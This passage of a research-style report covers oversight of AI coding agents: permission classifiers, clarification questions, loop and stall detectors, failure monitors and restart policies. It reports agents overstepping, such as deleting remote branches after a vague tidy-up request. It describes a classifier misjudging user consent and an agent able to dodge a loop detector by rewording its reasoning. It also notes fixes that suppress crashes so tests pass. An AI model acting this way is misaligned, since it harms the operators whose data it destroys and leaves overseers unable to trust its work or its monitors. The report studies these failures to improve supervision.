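| Auto mode, at Anthropic's rates | 40 | 8.3 of 10 | Only after repeated blocks |
| Auto mode, at the independent rates | About 1,980 | 1.9 of 10 | More, because repeated blocks are likelier |

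The rows come from different sets of actions. Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command, while the independent scenarios often depended on what a vague request had authorised. Most of the classifier misses Anthropic found also involved authorisation. The classifier usually recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Auto mode therefore looks suitable for saving attention on routine work but much less dependable for vague requests such as "clean up the old branches". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

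Block counts from real use don't show how accurate the classifier is. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of one customer's sessions included a block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one block.

Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, distrusts protections that rely on AI because their behaviour isn't deterministic. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network access by fixed rules. A sandbox also saves the operator's attention, since actions inside it need no approval. However, someone has to configure it for each new tool, and it doesn't prevent permitted actions that the operator didn't want.

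### Whether agents ask when a task is underspecified

Researchers usually test how agents seek clarification by removing information from a complete task and letting the agent question a simulated user who has it. Ambig-SWE, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, does this with software bugs. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents prompted to decide for themselves whether to ask questions, as in Ambig-SWE, often fail to ask necessary ones.

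An agent can instead generate several programs from the same request and ask about the points where they behave differently. This finds more of the open decisions, but *CONTRA* notes that it produces many unnecessary questions, presumably because the user doesn't care about every difference. *CONTRA* therefore searches broadly for possible questions and then filters them. With the same model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands, and it did better on a combined score that penalises unnecessary ones.

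Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely in 300 sessions of simulated office work, all with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but the model's 52% asking rate doesn't establish that, because every task's instructions were missing something. Some of the gaps were harmless, and GPT-5.2 asked up to five questions in a session, so it may have asked too much in some sessions and too little in others. It succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet. But success is a poor measure of question quality here, because the tasks were so hard that even agents with full instructions mostly failed.

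A useful test has to penalise agents both for asking unnecessary questions and for failing to ask when they should. HiL-Bench does this, as Gulati and colleagues describe it. If every task in a benchmark had something missing, an agent that always asked at the start would get full marks for timing.

### Training with a price on the user's effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, put the user's effort into the reward. They rewrote bug reports of about 194 words as vague requests of about 11. A language model with the full report played the user and sorted each question by the effort needed to answer it:

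- Low effort means that the full report contains the answer.
- Medium effort means that it doesn't, and the user thinks about the question and then says they don't know.
- High effort means that the user would have to do extra work, such as reading the code.

The reward has three parts:

R = task success + question effort + fit with the user's preferences.

The effort part adds 0.05 if every question is low-effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. If a solved task is worth $40, those penalties are equivalent to $4 and $20. The preferences are about style, such as short questions, multiple choice, or everything in one message. Training used 12 kinds of preference, and the evaluation added eight that the model hadn't seen.

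Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter open model, Seed-OSS-36B, to find the functions that a fix would have to change. In the table, a session counts as low-effort if the user never had to do more than repeat something from the full report. If the agent delivers a wrong solution without asking any questions, the session counts as high-effort.

| Model | Accuracy in finding functions | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
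|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Trained without the effort part | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Trained on all three parts | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

The full reward made questions much easier to answer and barely reduced accuracy. In a preliminary test without penalties or bonuses, the model asked 4.65 questions per session, about half of them good. Penalties alone reduced this to 0.81, with 90% of them good, and adding the bonus raised it to 1.10, with 93% of them good. Training also raised the share of sessions with a question from 50% to 100% on vague requests, while the share stayed low on precise ones.

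When the same model had to write the fix as well, its success rate on vague requests rose from 29% to about 36%. On precise requests, it fell from 55.8% to about 53%, a drop that could be due to chance with 100 tasks.

The reward still accounts for attention only partly. The penalty for ten low-effort questions is no larger than for one, and it doesn't depend on whether the user is busy, because the simulated user has nothing else to do. The training formula also limits the total reward to between 0 and 1, so the penalties have no effect in a run that fails outright, however many difficult questions the model asks a stuck user.

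Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents. The trained model scored 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 before training and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the tasks. Participants judged the trained model's number of questions about right in 79% of sessions, and more often found that the other two asked too few. But some complained of generic or repeated questions, and the trained model asked more high-effort questions than the others, contrary to its training in simulation. Because participants were paid to work with the agent and could look up the full problem description, the study measured how well people liked the questions but not how much time and attention they would take from someone with other work.

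CollabLLM, a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues, also trains models with simulated users, on mathematics, coding and document editing. Sun and colleagues say it rewards engagement and object that the reward overlooks the effort users spend answering.

Later work by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues lets the user set a penalty for the effort of reading and answering questions, and the assistant applies this penalty while it runs. An operator could then raise the penalty before a deadline and lower it on a quiet afternoon, which is hard to do with a preference fixed in training. However, the assistant has to simulate answers and their consequences before each decision, so saving the operator's attention takes more compute.

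### Questions that a budget might suppress

A tight budget can stop an agent from asking a question that would have prevented a disaster. With a quota, this can happen because the agent has already used up its questions. Gulati and colleagues cite a proof by Plaut and colleagues that an agent must keep asking for help at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, so any fixed quota will eventually run out where that result applies.

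A price on interruptions can't run out the way a budget can, but whether the agent asks still depends on its confidence. Suppose a database change has a 2% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $2,000. Asking the operator about the change is worth $40. If the agent estimates the chance at 0.1%, it values the question at $2 and goes ahead without asking. An unlimited budget wouldn't help, because the agent would still judge the question unnecessary.

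The usual reply is to require approval for every irreversible action, whatever the agent's budget or confidence. This works for the database change. It would also catch many of auto mode's misses, in which the classifier recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. But the operator would also have to confirm actions they have already clearly requested.

The exemption also relies on people reading the prompts. Suppose exempt actions are wrong once in 1,000 times, a mistake costs $2,000, and a proper check takes a minute of the reviewer's time, worth $1. A perfect reviewer prevents $2 of expected damage per prompt. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes, like the testers in Anthropic's study, prevents only 27 cents, which is less than the check costs. If a mistake costs $50,000, even that reviewer prevents $6.80 per prompt. The exemption should therefore depend on the size of the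 possible loss as well as on whether the action can be undone. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but doesn't need a prompt. Keeping the list of exempt actions short also helps reduce approval fatigue.

The agent is poorly placed to decide which actions qualify. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after a vague request to tidy up, and Anthropic also warns that agents can mistake a shared resource for a private one. A fixed list is more predictable but will miss some cases, such as a harmless-looking script that emails every customer. An exemption also stalls unattended work, because an agent that reaches an exempt action at 2 a.m. has to skip it or wait until morning.

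Making the action reversible often takes less effort than asking the operator about it. An agent can rename a table instead of dropping it, take a snapshot before a migration, or push to a new branch instead of overwriting an old one. This lowers L, so under the ordinary rule the agent no longer needs to ask. Horvitz similarly recommended in 1999 that a system unsure of the user's goal should do less but do it correctly.

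None of this protects against a misunderstood goal. If every edit is easy to undo, an agent can spend three hours building the wrong feature without triggering an exemption for irreversible actions. In Gulati and colleagues' experiments, an answer about the goal helped most in the first tenth of the run. An operator who uses a quota could therefore exempt one early question about the goal, which would cost about $5 per run if the agent always asked it.

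## Alarms for effort without progress

A progress alarm signals that an agent keeps spending without measurable progress toward the goal. It can come from the harness, a separate program or a second model. It helps because a spending cap stops a stuck agent only after the money is gone, and an agent that hasn't detected that it is stuck is unlikely to ask for help.

### Measuring progress

An agent makes progress when it raises the chance that the run will end in a correct fix, or lowers the expected effort needed to reach one. Nobody can measure either directly while the agent is running, so alarms rely on substitutes, all of which can trigger false alarms or miss runs that are stuck.

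| Measure | Can stay flat while | Can rise while |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that newly pass | The agent is still finding the cause | The agent hides a crash instead of fixing it |
| Errors not seen before | A fix needs several edits before the message changes | Each edit introduces a new fault |
| Files or facts not seen before | The agent knows the cause and is writing the fix | The agent reads an irrelevant part of a large project |
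| Changes to the patch | The agent is reading or testing | The agent tries edits that can't work |
| A second model's estimate of success | The estimate reflects only how hard the task looks | The agent describes its work confidently |

The number of newly passing tests is the measure closest to what the operator wants, but it can stay at zero for most of a successful run. In an earlier example, a failed attempt produced a log that raised the next attempt's chance of success to 50%, even though no new test had passed. The number can also rise because of a bad fix. If ten tests crash because a setting is missing, an agent can make the program use an empty value instead. Eight of the tests may then pass, although the program now ignores the setting.

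In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used passing tests to train a monitor that predicts failure. They replayed recorded runs and, after each edit, counted how many of the tests that a correct fix should make pass were already passing. This works on a benchmark, where the tests come with a known fix. An operator with a new bug may have only one failing test, so the count stays at zero until the bug is fixed.

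Comparing the agent's patch with a known fix doesn't separate successful attempts from failed ones very well either. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired successful and failed attempts at the same task and measured how much of the known fix each finished patch overlapped. The successful attempt had the greater overlap in 62% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

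An agent can look productive for hours without making progress. Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision* describes a run in May 2026 in which a supervisor assigned a worker agent another small task whenever it reported one done. The run lasted six hours, covered 88 tasks, and used about 1.19 billion tokens by the company's unaudited count. Even at the Opus 5.5 price for cached reading, that many tokens would cost about $240. Most of the later tasks were earlier ones under new names, but each produced new output, so an alarm based on changed files would not have gone off. Mumega now requires a review when someone could name the next task by changing one word in the name of the last.

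### Detecting repetition

Most tools look for repetition, which is much easier to measure than progress. A typical detector works like this:

1. After each tool call, the harness turns the tool's name and arguments into a short fingerprint, using a hash function that always gives the same output for the same input.
2. It keeps the fingerprints of the most recent calls.
3. It counts how many match the newest one, either in a row or anywhere in that window.
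4. When the count reaches a threshold, it warns the model, blocks the call or ends the run.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that uses a window of 20 calls to catch loops within three repetitions. Its developers added it after agents kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. Their older safeguards counted repeated use of the same kind of tool, so they couldn't distinguish retrying one file from reading several different files.

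*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a loop as two actions i < j with

hash(actionᵢ) = hash(actionⱼ) and j − i ≤ W,

where W is the size of the window. Taken literally, this would flag an agent that runs a test, edits the code and runs the test again. Practical detectors require more matches, or include the result of the call in the comparison.

The thresholds in the table come from documentation and source code. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* lists five patterns, including repeated errors from an overfull context. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, has loop detection on by default. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, gives its rules. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research harness. huaiyuWangh added the rule for Crush, another open-source agent, in *fix*. LoopGuard is a small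 monitoring tool, and OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* is part of a kit for building agents on many providers' models.

| Tool | Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Same action, same result | 4 times |
| OpenHands | Same action, ending in an error | 3 times |
| OpenHands | Two action-result pairs in alternation | 6 cycles |
| Gemini CLI, according to *Harness Engineering* | Identical tool calls | 5 |
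| Gemini CLI, according to *Harness Engineering* | Identical pieces of text | 10 |
| Research harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | Identical calls in a row | Reminder at 5, stop at 8 if they keep failing |
| Crush, according to huaiyuWangh | Same call with the same output | More than 5 times in 10 steps |
| LoopGuard | Same error message | 3 times |
| LoopGuard | Spending without changing a file | 10 minutes |
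| OpenRouter | Same call with the same inputs | Record at 2, block at 3, stop at 6 |

Raising the alarm threshold slightly costs little. Suppose a healthy agent repeats its previous call 10% of the time. In a run of 100 turns, a threshold of three identical calls in a row produces almost one false alarm on average, while a threshold of five produces fewer than one per 100 runs. At turn 100, waiting for the two extra repeats costs about ten cents in input tokens. Real repeats tend to come in streaks, though, so a higher threshold helps less than these figures suggest.

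An agent waiting for a 20-minute build may check its status every minute and get the same answer each time. The source file *doom loop*, published on Hugging Face, includes the result in the fingerprint, so repeated checks look different only if the answer changes. The guide *loop detection* treats such polling as a separate pattern. When it compares outputs, it ignores process numbers and running times, which would make every output look new. OpenHands compares the agent's stated reasoning as well as its action, so an agent that words its reasoning differently each time could escape detection.

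Most of these rules miss the agent in the example with the missing database server, which alternates between editing the code and running the same test. The edits all differ, so rules about identical calls in a row never fire. A window of ten steps contains only five test runs, one too few for Crush's rule. LoopGuard's timer doesn't fire either, because the files keep changing. Its rule about recurring errors would catch the problem on the third test, if the error message stays exactly the same.

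Even a working detector can save very little. In the Django run that Hu and colleagues analysed, stopping after the third of the eight identical test failures would have saved about 2% of the run's cost.

Repetition can also be legitimate. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a user of the coding editor Cursor reports that its loop detection halted an agent that was playing a puzzle game. A reply to another user in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* acknowledges that loop detection sometimes fires wrongly during long tasks with many changes.

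Some tools use a second model to check whether an agent is stuck. According to *Harness Engineering*, Gemini CLI asks a model to check for loops once a single request has taken 30 turns. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) calls a judge model only after a rule has been triggered. The judge sees the last 24 actions, the names of edited files and the recurring errors, but not the task or the contents of any file. It is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. *Harness Engineering* also reports that the developers of the agent Pi deliberately left out stuck detection, and that Pi has no turn limit or spending cap.

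### Predicting failure early

A trained monitor can look for subtler signs than repetition. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on recorded runs of Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. The model reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, then estimates the chance that the run will fail. It raises an alarm only after the first 20 steps, and only after several high estimates. The researchers set the alarm threshold based on the share of successful runs they were willing to stop by mistake.

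The table shows the results when the harness ends each flagged run. The last column compares the tokens saved with the fixes lost and gives the break-even value of a fix, as a multiple of an average run's cost. If a fix is worth more than that, ending flagged runs loses money.

| Allowed share of good runs stopped | Failing runs caught | Good runs lost per 100 runs | Tokens saved | Break-even value of a fix |
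|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 3.2 | 20.4% | 6.4 times |
| 10% | 45.5% | 6.6 | 28.0% | 4.2 times |
| 25% | 68.3% | 16.0 | 49.0% | 3.1 times |

If a run costs $3 and a fix is worth $40, the monitor's strictest setting saves $61 over 100 runs but loses fixes worth $128, so ending flagged runs is a bad policy for that operator even when the monitor is at its most careful. Across four models, this setting saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens, and ending flagged runs broke even when a fix was worth about 5 to 6.5 times the cost of a run. The monitor still did much better than a plain step counter, which saved 11.4% of tokens on Qwen3.6-27B and lost about as many good runs.

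Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether such monitors detect bad attempts or only hard tasks. They used 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness, with many attempts at the same tasks. At 20,000 tokens into a run, their predictors, including a monitor adapted from Wang and colleagues, did no better than chance at telling a successful attempt from a failed one on the same task. In the largest dataset, 88% of agents still running at that point had run tests, and 33% had edited code.

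The signal improved slightly later in the runs. In the largest dataset, a simple predictor based on counts of the agent's actions picked the better attempt in 54% of pairs at 40,000 tokens and 56% at 60,000, but by then only 23% of runs were still going.

The two studies are compatible. Wang and colleagues' monitor can fire much later, and it caught fewer failures when they removed the agent's recent steps from its input. Those steps may show that the attempt is failing, but they also show more about how hard the task is. An operator who only wants to save tokens can use either kind of evidence, but one who plans to restart needs to know that this particular attempt is bad, because the new one will face the same task.

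### Continuing or restarting

Srinivasan and colleagues replayed their recorded runs to compare three policies with a total limit of 75,000 tokens per task. Under the first, every run continued. Under the other two, the harness stopped half of the runs at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt, which had to finish within the remaining 55,000. One policy stopped the half with the lowest predicted success, and the other stopped a random half.

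| Agent | Solved when all continue | Solved with low-scoring half restarted | Solved with random half restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The researchers also tried thresholds that restarted far fewer or far more than half of all runs, with limits from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. In 216 of 224 combinations, letting runs continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting them. Where the predictor beat random restarts, the gain came mainly from which tasks it restarted, and almost none came from picking out the worse attempts at a task.

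These token counts leave out re-reading, so they understate the cost of continuing. One run of 75,000 tokens requires about 64% more reading than a run of 20,000 followed by a fresh one of 55,000. Restarting could therefore be cheaper in dollars than the study suggests, but it would still solve fewer tasks.

Keeping the agent's edits makes a restart more useful. In Wang and colleagues' method, a new agent starts with an empty history and a fresh budget, and gets the old patch to inspect, apply or discard. They wanted to keep the work without the reasoning that might have misled the first agent. With the 25% setting, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens. Restarting from scratch reached only 66.8% and used 18.2% more tokens.

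At $3 a run, restarting with the old agent's patch costs about $25 per additional fix, which is worthwhile if a fix is worth $40. Restarting from scratch costs about $270 per additional fix. The patch also limits the harm from false alarms. When the monitor had stopped a run that would have succeeded, the new agent failed in 8.8% of cases with the patch and 27.5% without it. However, the harness has to let the old agent finish its current edits before saving the patch. When the harness cut the agent off immediately, the failure rate with the patch rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

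### When to alert a person

The rule for asking a question also applies to an alert. If s is the chance that a run has stalled, w the further waste if nobody intervenes, and a the attention cost of an alert, the harness should send one when

s > a / w.

If a stalled run would waste another $30 and an alert costs $5, the harness should alert the operator once the chance of a stall exceeds one in six. This assumes that a healthy run continues undisturbed. If the alarm also halts the run, and halting a healthy one loses h, the condition becomes s · w > a + (1 − s) · h, which gives

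s > (a + h) / (w + h).

Pausing at turn 100 until the operator replies might lose only the prompt cache, worth about $1, which would raise the threshold from 17% to 19%. Ending a healthy run that would have produced $20 of net value raises the threshold to 50%. If the harness ends that run without alerting anyone, a is zero and the threshold is 40%.

Many runs would waste less than $30 more if they stalled. If a stalled agent would use only another $3, the saved compute alone can't justify a $5 alert, but the alert can still be worthwhile because the operator may be able to rescue the fix. In the missing-server case, a short answer saves $3 of tokens and makes possible a fix worth $40, so an alert pays off when the chance of a stall is above 12%. Alarms for cheap runs should therefore focus on problems that a person can solve.

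False alarms use up the attention that the detector is meant to save. Suppose five of 100 runs stall, each stall would waste $30, and the detector catches four of them. Each alert costs $5 of the operator's time. If the detector also fires on 10% of healthy runs, the operator gets 13.5 alerts on average, which cost $67.50 and save $120. If it fires on 25% of healthy runs, the alerts cost $139 and still save only $120.

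The more often a detector checks a run, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 2% false-alarm rate, ten independent checks will interrupt about 18% of healthy runs.

After too many false alarms, operators may also stop responding. If they act on only half of the 13.5 alerts, the savings fall from $120 to $60. The alarm then loses $7.50, assuming a dismissed alert takes as much attention as one they act on. A second check before the alert can prevent some of this. If it removes four in five false alarms and one in four real ones, the operator gets 4.9 alerts. An operator who acts on every alert then gains about $65, compared with $52.50 without the check.

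### Responding without a restart

The response that uses the fewest resources is a message to the agent. The comments in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs* describe sending a "take a step back" message first and stopping the run only if the loop returns. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for running bioinformatics pipelines, makes a looping model summarise its work. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases. A summary suited this model because it tended to repeat a call when it should have finished. Summarising may not help an agent that still needs a new idea to find a bug.

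*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a message of this kind that points out the repeated failure and tells the model to try something else. The study tested the message together with changes to the agent's context and command safeguards, so the results can't isolate the message's effect.

Compacting the history removes clutter, but the summary may preserve the mistaken belief that caused the loop. OpenClaw, another agent with loop detection, reports an error if the same call keeps recurring after a summary.

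A process reward model evaluates an agent's intermediate steps instead of only its final result, and can correct the agent while it works. SWE-PRM, a 2025 method by Gandhi and colleagues, uses a stronger model to look for known kinds of mistakes and add advice to the agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser, at 12 to 15 cents a task.

| Agent's model | Solved alone | Solved with SWE-PRM |
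|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% |

The researchers think advice disrupts the reasoning of stronger models. The test had only 100 tasks, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the results give little reason to correct a capable agent routinely.

Switching to a stronger model makes more sense if the agent lacks ability. OpenRouter can run one turn on a stronger model and then switch back. Doing this at turn 100 loses the cache, which costs about $1, a fifth of the cost of asking the operator. But no model can deduce from the code whether the operator wants an old test changed, so an agent stuck on such a question should ask.

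An agent should stop when no next step is worth its cost, but it should still leave the operator with something useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent report what it accomplished and why it couldn't finish, suggest what would help, and save its state so that someone can resume the work.

### Many short attempts or one long run

An operator can also avoid long stalls by dividing the budget in advance. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) gave models up to $2 for each of 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They compared one long run of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with three runs that each had a third of the budget, and with repeated single calls that each produced a complete solution. Repeated single calls solved more problems than either kind of agent run at every budget, even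 with prompt caching. One weakness the researchers found was that the agents repeatedly made small changes to a wrong approach and never reconsidered it.

They also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If a method succeeds with probability p and costs c per attempt, the operator should repeat the one with the highest

−ln(1 − p) / c.

The score uses a logarithm because the failure probabilities of independent attempts multiply. Suppose a single call succeeds 10% of the time and costs 50 cents, while an agent run succeeds 40% of the time and costs $3. The call scores 0.21 and the agent run scores 0.17, so the call is better. Six calls cost the same $3 as one agent run and succeed at least once 47% of the time.

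The experiment covers only contest problems. These are self-contained, so the model has no project to explore, and the contest site's judge automatically identifies a correct answer. An operator without reliable tests would have to review the six solutions to find out whether any of them works.

The rule also needs the chance of success on the particular task, because an average over many tasks exaggerates the benefit of trying again. In the runs that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way, with a correlation between 0.71 and 0.82. If an agent solves 40% of tasks on average and the correlation is ρ, two attempts at a random task both fail with probability

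0.6² + ρ · 0.4 · 0.6.

If two attempts are independent (ρ = 0), at least one succeeds 64% of the time, and the second attempt adds 24 percentage points to the success rate. When ρ is 0.8, the second attempt adds only 5 points, for a success rate of 45%.
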